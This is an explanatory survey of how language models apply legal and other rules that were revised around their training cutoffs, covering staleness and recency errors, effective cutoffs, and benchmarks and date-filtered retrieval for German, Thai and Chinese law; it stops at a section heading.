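# How language models handle rules that were revised after most of their training data was written

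## What changes for a model when a rule is revised

A large language model generates text by predicting which words are likely to follow the ones before them. It learns to do this through training, which uses an enormous body of text to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The weights then normally stay fixed until the developer releases another version, but rules can change in the meantime. Legislatures amend statutes, courts overrule precedents, medical bodies withdraw recommendations, programmers rename functions in software libraries, and companies rewrite their refund policies. A model in daily use may therefore have learned two or three versions of the same rule, or only a version that has lapsed, and its answers depend on which version it uses.

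The *training cutoff* is the date after which little or no text entered a model's training data. *Parametric knowledge* is what the model can recall from its weights, without documents in the prompt (the text that a user or developer supplies with a question). The *attestation* of one version of a rule is the amount of training text that states or uses it. A law that stood for forty years is usually well attested in textbooks, court reports and forum posts, while its replacement has almost no attestation at first.

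Suppose a rule on rented housing requires a tenant to give one month's notice before leaving, and a revision raises this to two months for any notice given on or after 1 January 2024. The *governing version* is the one that applies to the facts in question, which may be the old one. If a tenant gave notice in November 2023, the old text governs, even if someone asks about it in 2026.

A model makes an *old-rule error* (papers also call this staleness) when it applies the one-month rule to a notice of March 2024, and a *new-rule error* (recency bias, or newer-law bias) when it applies the two-month rule to the notice of November 2023. Either error can be detected only with a *separating item*, a question to which the two versions of the rule give different answers. A question about six weeks' notice is a separating item because six weeks is long enough under the old version but too short under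 the new one. Three months' notice satisfies both versions, so a correct answer there doesn't show which one the model used.

Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, describe a real case. They asked Llama 3.1 70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, whether manufacturing workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. The EU had made that figure its limit in February 2024. The model went by outdated American workplace standards with higher thresholds, and gave no sign of doubt. Its training data probably ended around October 2023, so the EU's revision came too late for it. (The case is a little untidy, because an American standard is not an earlier version of a European one.)

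### Four situations and three explanations

If a rule is revised after a model's training cutoff and the model isn't given the new text, its weights contain only the old rule, so it can't give the new one except by a lucky guess. A revision made before the cutoff may appear in only a few passages of the training data, compared with decades of writing about the old rule. Some revisions are made early enough that the training data contains more about the new rule than the old one.

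Someone can also put the new text in the prompt. This can create a context-memory conflict, a contradiction between the prompt and what the model learned in training, which supplying the update does not always resolve. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that replacing an unrelated statement in the prompt with an obsolete one lowered both tested models' accuracy, even though the prompt also contained the update. Every answer that changed from right to wrong gave the obsolete value.

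There are three competing explanations for a model's default, the version of a rule it gives when nothing in the question points to either version. The model may default to the older version because it is older. It may default to the version that appears more often in its training data, regardless of age. Or it may default to the version in force when its training data ends, as though that date were today. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

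| Situation | Prefers the older version | Prefers the better attested version | Prefers the version in force at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision after the cutoff, model not told | Old | Old | Old |
| Revision before the cutoff, thinly attested | Old | Old | New |
| Revision before the cutoff, well attested | Old | New | New |
| New text in the prompt | If the prompt fails to prevail: old | If the prompt fails to prevail: whichever has more training text | If the prompt fails to prevail: whichever was in force at the cutoff |

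Revisions made after the cutoff can't distinguish between the three explanations, which all predict the same answer. An investigator needs two kinds of revision from before the cutoff. The cutoff explanation differs from the other two on revisions that appear rarely in the training data, while the age explanation differs from the other two on those that appear often. When the prompt includes the new text, the explanations predict the direction of a failure but not how often it happens.

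It is hard to measure how often a rule appears in a model's training data, because most developers don't publish that data. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) could count mentions of medical studies year by year in Dolma, the open corpus of about three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) used to train the OLMo models. For closed models, researchers have to use proxies such as a rule's age or the popularity of its Wikipedia page.

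### Ninety passages against ten

Suppose the training data contains 100 passages on the notice period, 90 with the old rule and 10 with the new. A model that reproduces these frequencies gives the old rule 90% of the time. But many applications set the model to output its most probable answer, which here is always the old rule. A model that gives the old rule every time may therefore only be reflecting a majority in its training data.

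Real models do follow frequency to a considerable degree. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that how often a fact appears in the training text strongly predicts whether a model recalls it. In the experiment closest to the 90/10 example, Krestnikov (*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, 2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems solved under two contradictory systems, one correct and one wrong but consistent. With equal shares of text, the models had no clear preference. When the wrong system supplied 60% of the text, they rated its answer above the correct one in 72% of pairs, and when it supplied 80%, they did so in 90% of pairs. These percentages measure how often the wrong answer was rated higher, not the probability the models gave it, so they don't translate directly into "nine times in ten".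 The experiment is good evidence that how often a rule appears in the training text matters, but neither system was older than the other, so it doesn't show whether a rule's age matters.

Larger models also hold contradictory versions of a fact at once. *DYNAMICQA* (2024) predicted that models would produce several competing answers for facts that change over time, and *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) deliberately produced this effect by fine-tuning four models (training them further) on conflicting pairs of facts. GPT-2 XL then gave the two versions average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41, compared with 0.66 for a fact with no conflicting version.

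A date in the question can make the same model favor the new rule, despite the 90/10 split in the passages. Suppose 2024 appears in nine of the ten passages that state the new rule, and in three outdated guides among the 90 that state the old one. Among passages that mention 2024, the new rule's share is then 9 / (9 + 3) = 0.75. A model that reproduces frequencies and takes the date into account would give the new rule three times in four, instead of one time in ten. Other cues should work the same way, such as the name of the amending act or the number of a form that did not exist before it.

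*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) examines how a date in the prompt changes the answer in four open models. The prompts had the form "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where 2010 calls for Real Madrid and 2020 for Juventus. The year alters the model's internal representation of Ronaldo and also feeds directly into the final step that picks the next word. When the researchers copied the representation from a prompt with one year into a prompt with another, the answer for the first year became more likely and the answer for the second less likely, while answers for other years barely changed. They kept only questions that the models answered correctly, so the experiment shows how a date cue works when it succeeds, but not how often it succeeds.

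The word "current" is a much weaker cue for a model than a specific year. Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026), in *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, point out that a model can be biased toward identifying the "current" US president as whichever president its training text mentions most.

### Effective cutoffs

The cutoff explanation assumes that a model's knowledge reaches to its cutoff. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) showed that this can be badly wrong. They defined a model's *effective cutoff* for a resource, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version that the model matches best. To find it, they collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured the model's perplexity, or how badly it predicts a text, on every version. The month with the lowest perplexity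 marks the effective cutoff.

Models trained on the Pile, a dataset that included a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, had an effective cutoff of March 2020, as expected. Models trained on RedPajama had an effective cutoff of mid-2019, although their training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023.

A model may have learned an older version of a rule than its advertised cutoff suggests, because its training data contains many old pages. Developers rely on Common Crawl, a recurring public copy of much of the web, and a crawl from 2023 still includes many pages from earlier years. Software that removes duplicates misses copies that differ by a few characters or edits, so several versions of one article survive. Over 80% of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's training data came from versions older than 2023. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a layperson who takes tax advice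 from a model that has an advertised cutoff of 2023 but has effectively learned the 2022 tax code.

The gap between models' actual cutoffs and those estimated from perplexity persisted in the next generation of open models. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) applied the perplexity method to Llama 3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, both with training data up to December 2023, and got May 2019 and September 2018 respectively. The paper treats the discrepancy, which averaged 2.71 years over 13 models, as the method's error. It estimates the cutoff more closely from verb tense, by finding the year at which the continuation of "In [year] there" changes from "was" to "is" or "will". This is fair if the aim is to date the end of the training data, but the discrepancy is the relevant result for anyone who wants to know which version of a page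 a model reproduces most readily.

Commercial models from 2026 appear to do better, though on a different measure. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models on 200 multiple-choice questions about financial facts from each month, and identified the month in which each model's accuracy settled at its low level. That month was June 2026 for both Claude Haiku 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This matches the cutoff Anthropic states for Haiku, but Sol's stated cutoff is 16 February, so a stated date can also be too early. However, Haiku's accuracy had been falling since October 2025, which suggests that training data covers the last months before a cutoff thinly.

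This may not fully carry over to rules, because a question about what happened in May has no older answer that a model could give instead of the right one. With a revised rule, a model could have learned that a notice period changed in May and still give the old period by default.

Asking a model for its own cutoff is not a reliable way to find it. When Pęzik and colleagues asked Grok-4, from xAI, the answer was November 2023, about a year earlier than the cutoff they measured.

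### Moving a model's default year

*Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) measured which year a model's answers fit when the question gives no date. It used 20,148 questions built from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. LLaMA2-70B had a training cutoff of September 2022, but its answers fitted 2019 best. On a word-overlap scale of 0 to 100, it scored 17.2 against the correct answers for 2022 and 55.9 against the answer from whichever year fitted best for each question. Some of that difference is bound to be chance, since the second score takes the best of up to two dozen comparisons, but a good part of it must come from answers that were true in some other year.

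A peak in 2019 fits poorly with two of the explanations. A bias toward the oldest version would produce a peak near 2000, and a bias toward the version in force at the model's cutoff would produce one in 2022. Attestation fits better if the training data contained less text about recent facts. Zhao and colleagues suspected that it did, but did not examine the data.

Prompting and fine-tuning both shifted the model's answers toward a chosen year. Adding "as of year 2022, the answer is" to the question, along with five worked examples, raised the score for 2022 from 17.2 to 27.4. Fine-tuning the model on answers from 2022 raised it to 27.9 without a date in the question. The training questions were ones where the model's own sampled answers already came close to the right one, so the fine-tuning mostly brought out existing knowledge rather than adding to it. Fine-tuning toward 2010 raised the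 score for that year to as much as 2.8 times the original.

Later work has moved from targeting a single year to the harder aim of giving whichever fact was true in the period asked about. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) trained a model on old and new facts together, then on pairs of better and worse answers. The second step raised the model's score on questions about the earlier period from 0.782 to 0.954. Knowledge editing, which changes the weights to replace an old fact with a new one, scored at most 0.303 on such questions.

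Telling a model the date has uneven effects. Van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned a small OLMo2 model to read the current year from its instructions. It named the right year for 94.6% of 351 target years, but its verb tenses matched the year for only 1.7%. Their experiments don't settle whether a model's choice between two versions of a rule would follow the given date as often as the stated year did, or as rarely as verb tense did.

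The order of training is one possible reason a model might favor the end of its data. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models invented facts and then trained them only on updated versions. The models switched to the new answer, but when asked whether the old answer was correct, they still confirmed it alongside the new one. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, trained a small Llama model on six datasets in sequence and could tell from its internal activity, with about 90% accuracy, whether it had learned about something early or late.

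So training order has a detectable effect on a model, and the latest training can override what came before. But ordinary training mixes text from all periods, as *TiMoE* (2025) notes, so the last passage a model trains on may well state the oldest version of a rule.

### Why a test needs both kinds of error

If a benchmark has 100 separating items, all governed by the new text, a model that picks between the versions at random will get about 50 wrong. All 50 will be old-rule errors, because new-rule errors are possible only on items governed by the old text. Reported alone, this result looks like a strong bias toward the old text. If the benchmark also had 100 items governed by the old text, the same model would make about 50 new-rule errors as well, and the apparent bias would disappear. A model that was actually biased toward the old text would make something like 60 old-rule errors and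 5 new-rule errors.

A benchmark made up only of historical cases under repealed law can reveal only errors in which a model applies the new rule instead of the old one, so almost any fallible model will look biased toward new rules. A model that always gives the newest text would score zero on this benchmark but perfectly on one made up only of cases under current law.

Benchmark answer keys also go out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found that larger Qwen models agreed more often with up-to-date answers than with the outdated ones in existing benchmarks, so a model scored against an old key can lose points for a correct answer.

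Even a benchmark with both kinds of error can't separate the effect of a version's age from the effect of how much training text reflects it if the older version has more text in every item, as it usually will for recent amendments. The benchmark also needs revisions old enough that the new version now appears in more text than the old one.

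## German and Thai statutes amended after training

Legislatures set the date on which an amendment takes effect, so a dated case under a statute has a definite right answer. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) presents 312 such cases from six German laws: the Civil Code, the Commercial Code, the Code of Criminal Procedure, the Federal Building Code, the Income Tax Act and the Fiscal Code, which covers tax procedure. Of these, 115 depend on amendments that took effect after 1 November 2024, the date the researchers treated as the training cutoff. The answers to the other 197 depend wholly or partly on older law that has since been replaced.

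One of the 115 concerns section 574b of the German Civil Code, which prescribes the form a tenant must use to object to a landlord's notice on grounds of hardship. Until the end of 2024 the objection had to be in writing, which in German law means a handwritten signature. Since 1 January 2025 "text form" has been enough, meaning a readable statement on a durable medium that names the sender. In the benchmark's case, a landlord gives notice on 10 February 2025, the tenant objects by email on 20 February, and the landlord rejects the objection because it isn't a signed letter. The objection is valid, but it would have been invalid if the tenant had sent the same email in December 2024.

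The researchers took the dated versions of each law from buzer.de, a private website. A program picked a recently changed section at random. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then checked that the change was substantive, such as a new deadline, amount or duty, and wrote a case dated after the change. A lawyer and two senior law students reviewed all 697 questions that the model produced for the benchmark and accepted fewer than half. They rejected any question with the same legal consequence under both versions, so the answer to each remaining question should depend on which version is applied.

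### Forty percent right

OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered the 115 questions. Gemini 3 Flash marked each answer from 0 to 1 on its outcome, reasoning, choice of provisions and which version of those provisions it applied. A legal expert independently marked 192 answers and mostly agreed with Gemini, though less closely on answers written without documents or with web search. Without documents, ChatGPT-5.1 earned a perfect mark for version on 13.9% of the questions and Claude on 5.2%. They earned perfect marks for outcome more often, on 40.0% and 24.3% of the questions respectively.

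ChatGPT-5.1 answered 46 of the 115 questions correctly, or 40%. Many of the questions call for a yes or a no, and a 40% score would be below chance on those. The old rule always gives the wrong answer on a yes-or-no separating item, so someone who faithfully applied the pre-2025 text of section 574b would always be wrong on such items, while someone who guessed would be right about half the time. If all 115 questions were of this kind, guessing would produce a score of 46 or lower only about one time in fifty.

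The shortfall doesn't show how often the model used the old rule, though. A model that applied the old rule to a fifth of the questions and guessed on the rest would score 40%. A model that always tried to apply the old rule but made reasoning errors on 40% of the questions would also score 40%, because when there are only two possible answers, an error in applying the old rule gives the correct one. On questions that ask for an amount or a deadline, guesses are rarely right, so a score below 50% isn't evidence that the model used the old rule.

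Prior and colleagues also point out that neither model earned a perfect mark for reasoning on any question. That is a strict standard, and ChatGPT-5.1's average mark for reasoning was poor but above zero, at about 0.2.

### Whether the models applied the old rule

The published scores don't establish the study's conclusion that in most cases the models confidently applied superseded provisions. The conclusion is plausible, though, and ChatGPT-5.1 never declined to answer.

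One problem with the test without documents is that its prompt instructed the models to answer only from the legal texts provided, and to reply with a fixed sentence if the information was insufficient. No texts were provided, so a model that followed the prompt literally would refuse every question. Claude refused 22 times. Excluding those questions raises its version score only from 5.2% to 6.5%, so refusals explain little of the failure, but the conflicting instruction may have affected the other answers too.

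The version mark itself is a bigger problem, because an answer can lose it in several ways. Applying the pre-2025 text of section 574b loses it, and citing some other section, naming no version or inventing a rule presumably does too. Wrong or incomplete provisions were common. ChatGPT-5.1 earned a perfect mark for its choice of provisions on 3.5% of the questions, and Claude on none. That mark is harsh, since both models earned it only about half the time even with the statute in the prompt. The study contains no count of old-rule errors, which would require a grader to sort each answer into old version, new version or neither.

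ChatGPT-5.1 applied the right version on 16 questions about rules that took effect after its training cutoff. Some of these answers may be lucky guesses. Others may be right because legislatures usually publish an amendment before it takes effect, so training data that ends in the autumn of 2024 can include a rule that applies from January 2025.

Even a clean count couldn't tell the three explanations apart, because these amendments came after the cutoff.

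### Filtering the statute book by date

The remedy that Prior and colleagues tested is retrieval with a *version filter*, a step that lets the search return only the text in force on the relevant date. They built it in two designs. For the tenancy question, one of them works like this:

1. A fixed text pattern finds the date in the question, here February 2025.
2. The system discards every version of every section that was not in force then. The version of section 574b that demanded a signature drops out at this point.
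3. The language model names the statute that the question concerns, here the Civil Code.
4. An embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, processes the question. The system compares the result with the stored passages of the Civil Code and selects the six closest.
5. The system puts the full sections containing those passages into the prompt, and the language model answers.

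The other design replaces the similarity measurement in the fourth step. It shows the language model the statute's table of contents and has it pick a few sections, much as a lawyer would with a printed code.

Both designs worked about equally well. ChatGPT-5.1's version score rose from 13.9% to between 73% and 75%, and Claude's from 5.2% to between 70% and 71%. Outcomes were fully correct on 83% to 87% of the questions. The filter had removed old texts from the prompt, so they can't have caused the remaining version errors. Perhaps the search missed the right section and the model answered from its training data.

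The researchers report that accuracy dropped substantially when they removed the date filter for a subset of questions, but they give no figure. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) uses French tax law to separate the benefit of filtering by date from the benefit of having any statute to read. Without documents, four leading models gave the exact answer about 7% of the time. Retrieval from a collection that held only the current text raised this to 11%. Retrieval by the date of the question raised it to 83%, close to the 87% the models reached when given the correct version directly. On these questions, nearly all the benefit of retrieval came from matching the text to the date. Retrieval from a company's document store can fail in the same way if it returns a refund policy without checking when the policy applied.

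Web search was a much less reliable substitute. With it, Claude's version score on the German questions rose to 55.7%, but ChatGPT-5.1's reached only 16.5%, hardly better than with no documents. Searching was optional for both models, and the study doesn't report how often they did it. ChatGPT-5.1 may have answered from memory more often, or it may have found outdated pages.

The German filter was also easy to apply because every question stated its date plainly. A real tenant might write "last spring" or mention several dates. Suppose the landlord's notice arrived in December 2024 and the tenant objected in January 2025. The benchmark's model answer implies that the date of the objection decides which form it needs. A filter set to the date of the notice would supply the old text, and the language model would then base a wrong answer on a genuine statute.

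### Questions governed by earlier law

The 197 questions under older law test for the opposite error. In one, a police officer stops a driver who smells of alcohol on 3 March 2017 and orders a blood sample, although a judge is available to authorize it. The order was unlawful because the Code of Criminal Procedure then reserved this decision to a judge unless delay would endanger the evidence. Since 24 August 2017, the police have been able to order such samples themselves in drink-driving cases, so a model that applies the current text to this stop makes a new-rule error.

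In 84 of these questions, the answer also draws on several provisions, some of which may still be current. One concerns an auditor who negligently approved false accounts in March 2020, causing a loss of €1.2 million. To answer correctly, a model must apply the rules on audits, breach of duty and liability, along with the €1 million cap on damages in force at the time. The cap is now €1.5 million for a company of this kind, so under current law the client would recover the full loss.

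Three newer models took this part of the test. The table gives the percentage of answers with a perfect mark for version.

| Model | Provisions needed | No documents | Web search | Filtered, by similarity | Filtered, by table of contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | One | 34.5 | 45.1 | 55.8 | 47.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | One | 15.0 | 62.8 | 73.5 | 68.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | One | 12.4 | 15.0 | 47.8 | 46.9 |
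| ChatGPT-5.2 | Several | 17.9 | 31.0 | 40.5 | 50.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Several | 9.5 | 58.3 | 52.4 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Several | 9.5 | 10.7 | 29.8 | 32.1 |

The filter helped every model, but less than it had with the recent amendments. ChatGPT-5.2 sometimes declined to answer even when given the filtered texts, up to 20 times in 84. On questions that needed several provisions, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with web search than with the six closest passages, perhaps because six passages don't always cover them all. DeepSeek has no search tool of its own, so the researchers ran a Google search and pasted short extracts into the prompt. It may have done poorly with web search because the extracts left out the sentence that mattered.

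The benchmark has questions on both sides of an amendment, but no model answered both sets. ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 were tested only on the recent amendments, and the three newer models only on the older law. The results therefore don't allow a comparison of one model's errors on old and new rules, which a claim about bias requires. The version score has the same weakness here as before. It shows that Claude Opus 4.5 rarely applied the right old text from memory, but it doesn't show that the model applied the current text instead.

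Prior and colleagues also looked for recency bias by splitting these questions at 30 October 2014, the midpoint of their date range. On a scale from 0 to 1, cases from the later period scored 0.04 to 0.06 higher on average. The difference was statistically significant only with web search, where it was 0.20 to 0.24. The researchers suspect that search engines favor newer pages, and they describe their evidence for a bias within the models as mixed.

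I would put it more strongly than "mixed" if the split measured the right thing, but it doesn't.

Superseded law governs the cases in both periods, so a model that always applied today's text would fail in both. The split compares how well a system handles the law of 2006 and the law of 2020, and a gap may only mean that the web has more material on the later law. TALD-Bench, a set of Chinese cases from before and after the Civil Code of 2021, offers more direct evidence of whether models apply new law to cases that old law governs.

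### How often the law changes

How much this matters depends on how often laws change after courts apply them in cases that people still ask about. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) measured this for Thailand by comparing the sections cited in 156,650 decisions from four courts, as they stood on the day of each decision, with the text on 1 September 2026. In 50.7% of the decisions, at least one cited section had changed or disappeared. The share was 67.1% for the Supreme Court, whose decisions go back to 1935, and 23.3% for a specialized appeal court whose decisions begin in 2016. The age of the decisions explains only part of this, since half the cases from the 2010s had a cited section rewritten within five years. Parliament has passed 1,031 acts since 2002, and 55% of them amended or repealed an earlier one.

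These figures overstate how often the rules themselves change. Thailand's section on dividing property after divorce used to refer to "the man and the woman" and now refers to "each spouse", but the division is equal under both versions. In 331 of the 759 benchmark cases that rest on amended sections, the amendment changed only the wording.

The researchers also audited 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions. The reference answers in 44 of them include statutes, but only ten benchmarks give a date for every question, and nine identify the version of the statute. The German benchmark, which is among the 53, grades models on the version, although the researchers report that none does. Their broader finding still holds, and it applies to their own earlier work. Two years after they built the first NitiBench on the statutes of 2024, 2.3% of its citations were out of date, including one to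 the section on the minimum age for marriage.

### What the wrong text costs

*NitiBench+* contains 1,670 court cases, each with the statutory text in force on the day of the decision and the current text. In one 2014 case, a woman had died without a spouse, children or living parents, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the Social Security Fund. The court refused because the statute did not include siblings among the eligible heirs. A 2015 amendment added them. A model agreed with the court when its prompt contained the 2014 text, but awarded the sister the money when it contained the current text.

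To measure how much such errors lowered scores on average, the researchers gave 13 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) the sections that the court had relied on, in either the old or the current version. Three other models graded the answers on the Thai Bar Council's scale from 0 to 10. Answers based on the current text of an amended section scored 0.25 points lower on average than answers based on the old text. The drop was 0.45 points when the amendment had changed the rule, but there was no drop when it had changed only the wording, however extensively. Even a small edit could change a rule significantly. For example, one amendment to the Bankruptcy Act removed a buyer's protection by altering a single cross-reference.

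The loss for repealed sections was 0.79. Because these sections have no current text, this figure measures the effect of missing the law rather than reading the wrong version of it.

The current text seldom changed the verdict. On amended law, the models agreed with the court in 59.2% of answers with the old text and 57.6% with the current text. Most of the loss came from weaker reasoning, which a benchmark that checks only verdicts would miss. Checking section numbers wouldn't help much either, because the models kept citing the right sections but in the wrong version.

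The stronger models' scores fell the most, by up to 0.45 points on amended law and 1.35 on repealed law. Akarajaradwong and colleagues attribute this to stronger models basing their answers more closely on the text they receive. If so, the models usually followed the supplied text over their memory, and a wrong document does more harm when the model is better. The experiment can't show which version of the law these models would have recalled without the text.

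The researchers then let the models search for the law themselves. As in the German system, the software applied the date filter, so the models never had to choose a version. Searching the law in force on the decision date instead of current law recovered 0.11 points on amended sections and 0.47 on repealed ones. The gain was limited because the search often failed for other reasons. With the filter, it succeeded 48% of the time in finding the sections that the court had used, compared with 40% when it searched current law. Models that rarely searched gained nothing from the filter.

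Newer commercial models have learned far more Thai law. As of 13 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led 33 models on 500 unpublished cases, with 7.78 points when it could search the law in force. It scored 7.40 from memory and 8.04 with the court's sections in the prompt. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the best open-weight model, gained much more from searching, rising from 3.79 to 6.39. All 6,157 sections that Claude Fable 5.1 cited from memory existed, but 53% of the citations from Nvidia's small Nemotron 3 Nano Omni did not.

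The German results come from 2025 models, so they probably understate what a current model can recall about a statute, though not about amendments made after its cutoff. The Thai scores average over changed and unchanged law, and the citation check doesn't distinguish between versions of a law when a model works from memory. We therefore can't determine from a high score whether the model recalls the old text, the new text or both.

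Of the 74 narcotics cases in the full benchmark, 69 rest on law that Parliament has since repealed. Even with a search of the law in force, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 6.50 on narcotics against 7.28 overall, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 6.39 against 7.54. The models' memory of the current drug code may have lowered their narcotics scores. But tax and public employment cases were about as hard on average and involved far fewer repealed sections, so the subject itself could account for the difference.

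### Models that search by date

A developer can train a model to include the date in its searches instead of having software set it. In *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this for Chinese law with LegalSearch-R1, a small model that can search the web and all historical versions of 16 statutes. They used reinforcement learning, which makes behavior more likely when it leads to a reward. The reward depended on the answer and its format, not specifically on mentioning a date. Searches with a date still rose from about 100 to more than 250 per step over 112 training steps. In the final test, LegalSearch-R1 made 502 dated searches, while comparable search models made between 97 and 227.

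The statute search has four stages. A language model extracts dates, article numbers and legal terms from the query. A filter then keeps only provisions whose period of validity overlaps with those dates. Next, the system ranks what remains in three ways: by exact keywords, by similarity of meaning and by a standard word-frequency formula called BM25. Finally, it combines the rankings into one score for each provision *d*:

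score(*d*) = 3 / (60 + keyword rank) + 2 / (60 + meaning rank) + 1 / (60 + BM25 rank)

The keyword ranking carries as much weight as the other two rankings combined. A provision that ranks first on keywords and tenth on both other lists scores 3/61 + 3/70, the same as one that ranks tenth on keywords and first on both other lists. This weighting suits statute searches, where users often name the article they want.

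In one inheritance dispute, a couple left a handwritten will from 2001, a notarized one from 2002 and an audio recording from 2004, the year they both died. Under the law of the time, a recording could not override a notarized will. Since the Civil Code took effect in 2021, the latest will prevails. LegalSearch-R1 found a web article about this change, searched the statutes for 2004 and correctly chose the notarized will. Fan and colleagues say the date filter kept the 2021 provisions out, but the search results they print for this case include two articles of the 2021 Code alongside the old law, so at least in this case the model had to reject the wrong version itself.

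LegalSearch-R1's largest gain was on reciting an article as it stood on a given date. It scored 96.73 out of 100 for overlap with the correct text, and the next best model, DeepSeek V3.2, scored 63.30. The comparison was uneven because only LegalSearch-R1 could look the articles up in its dated collection. On the other six tasks, it averaged 49.1 against 48.4 for DeepSeek V3.2, which is practically a tie but impressive for so small a model.

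The recitation task also produced the evidence in this group of studies most relevant to the three explanations. All the models were best at reciting versions from 2021 and 2022 from memory, and did worse on both earlier and later ones. This is hard to reconcile with a preference for the oldest version. It fits the cutoff explanation if the 2022 text was still in force when a model's data ended, and the attestation explanation if the training data simply contained the most text on those versions. Fan and colleagues favor the cutoff explanation, describing 2021 and 2022 as near the models' training cutoffs, but several of the models came out in 2025 and probably trained on later data as well. Every question gave a date, so the test measured how well models recall each version on request, not which one they give by default. Successive versions of an article also share much of their wording,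 so a model can recite the wrong one and still score well.

### Building the missing versions

A version filter can return only versions that somebody has assembled, which is an obstacle in Germany. Amending acts there contain instructions, such as replacing "3,000" with "5,000", rather than the finished text, so someone has to apply them to the existing law, a job that lawyers call consolidation. The official website offers only current law, sometimes after long delays, and no archive of earlier versions. Courts can also apply outdated rules. In October 2019, one barred evening matches at a new football stadium in Freiburg under noise limits that a more lenient regulation had replaced two years earlier.

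In *Risks and Limits of Automatic Consolidation of Statutes*, Prior, Hof and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, by having it apply 908 amendments to sections of four German codes. The model's output matched the published text exactly in 50.3% of cases. The rate ranged from 30.2% for the Income Tax Act to 75.9% for the Criminal Code.

Reconstructing a statute's history usually requires applying several amendments in sequence, so errors carry forward. For example, one amendment might insert a sentence with a threshold of €10,000, and a later one might extend that sentence to damage to public infrastructure. If the model fails to insert the sentence, it can't apply the later amendment correctly. Over 117 chains with an average of 2.79 amendments, the exact-match rate fell to 20.5%. This is roughly what compounding errors would produce, since a process that succeeds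 half the time at each step would complete 2.79 steps about 15% of the time.

Automatic similarity measures did little to reveal the errors, rating the single-step texts at about 98% on average. But one word can change a statute's meaning, such as "may" for "must" or "and" for "or". When a legal expert examined 100 of the inexact texts, 36 contained a material change to the section and another 12 contained a major change or one that affected someone's rights. Most would have been quick to correct once noticed.

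Some of the errors arose because the researchers had to extract the amendments from multi-column PDF files, which garbled some of the text and particularly affected the tax results. A stronger model with clean input would probably do better. Even so, Prior, Hof and colleagues recommend treating every such text as a draft for a person to check. The Thai experiment gives another reason to check, since a capable model given a faulty version of a statute is likely to follow it.

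## The Chinese Civil Code: choosing new law where old law governs

Unlike the German study, *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) recorded which wrong law each model cited. Its benchmark, TALD-Bench, consists of 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from the years after a new Civil Code replaced several older statutes. The models' mistakes were mostly citing the Code where an older statute governed, which is the strongest evidence against the idea that models fall back on old rules.

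### A guarantee from 2016

Suppose a company guarantees a supplier's bank loan in 2016, in a contract that doesn't specify the type of guarantee. The supplier defaults in 2019. The bank promptly demands payment from the company, which refuses, and a court decides the dispute in 2023.

The statute in force in 2016 was *The Guarantee Law of the Peoples Republic of China* (1995), which the People's Bank of China publishes in English. Under Article 19, a guarantor whose contract is unclear shares responsibility for the debt with the debtor, so the bank can demand payment from the company as soon as the loan is overdue. The Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2021, reverses this presumption. In China Justice Observer's translation, Articles 686 and 687 treat an unclear guarantee as a "general" one, so the guarantor can usually refuse to pay until the bank has taken the debtor to court or arbitration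 and failed to recover the full debt from the debtor's assets. The case is a separating item because the company must pay under the Guarantee Law but can refuse under the Code.

The Guarantee Law governs because of *non-retroactivity*, the principle that a new law does not normally change the legal consequences of events that came before it. The date of the judgment is irrelevant. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) uses a distinction from legal theory between rules that are *in force* and rules that are *applicable*. A rule is in force while it belongs to the legal system, and it is applicable to a case if the court must decide the case by it. In 2023 the Guarantee Law was no longer in force but was still applicable to this guarantee, so someone who applied the current law, however well they knew it, would get the case wrong.

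China's Supreme People's Court set out exceptions in rules that took effect on the same day as the Code. As Conventus Law (2021) explains, the Code applies if the relevant facts continue past that day. It also applies where the old law had no rule, unless this would clearly harm a party's rights, add to a party's obligations or upset reasonable expectations. Some of its provisions apply to earlier events, including those on standard contract terms and on the reputation of heroes and martyrs. Courts can also apply the Code where it better protects people's lawful rights, an exception known as beneficial retroactivity. This exception would be easy to misapply to the guarantee, where the Code favors the company only by taking away a right that the bank had when it made the loan.

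A version filter set to the right date may not be enough. From 2015, Korea applied new size limits to decide which firms count as small or medium enterprises. A provision at the end of the amending decree let firms that already had this status keep it until 31 March 2018, so a program that checks only the limits in force would wrongly classify some of them as having lost it three years early. Bae compared a program's results with the status that listed companies disclosed in their annual reports, and found that adding this provision to the program raised agreement from 83–86% to 89–90%.

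### How TALD-Bench scores an answer

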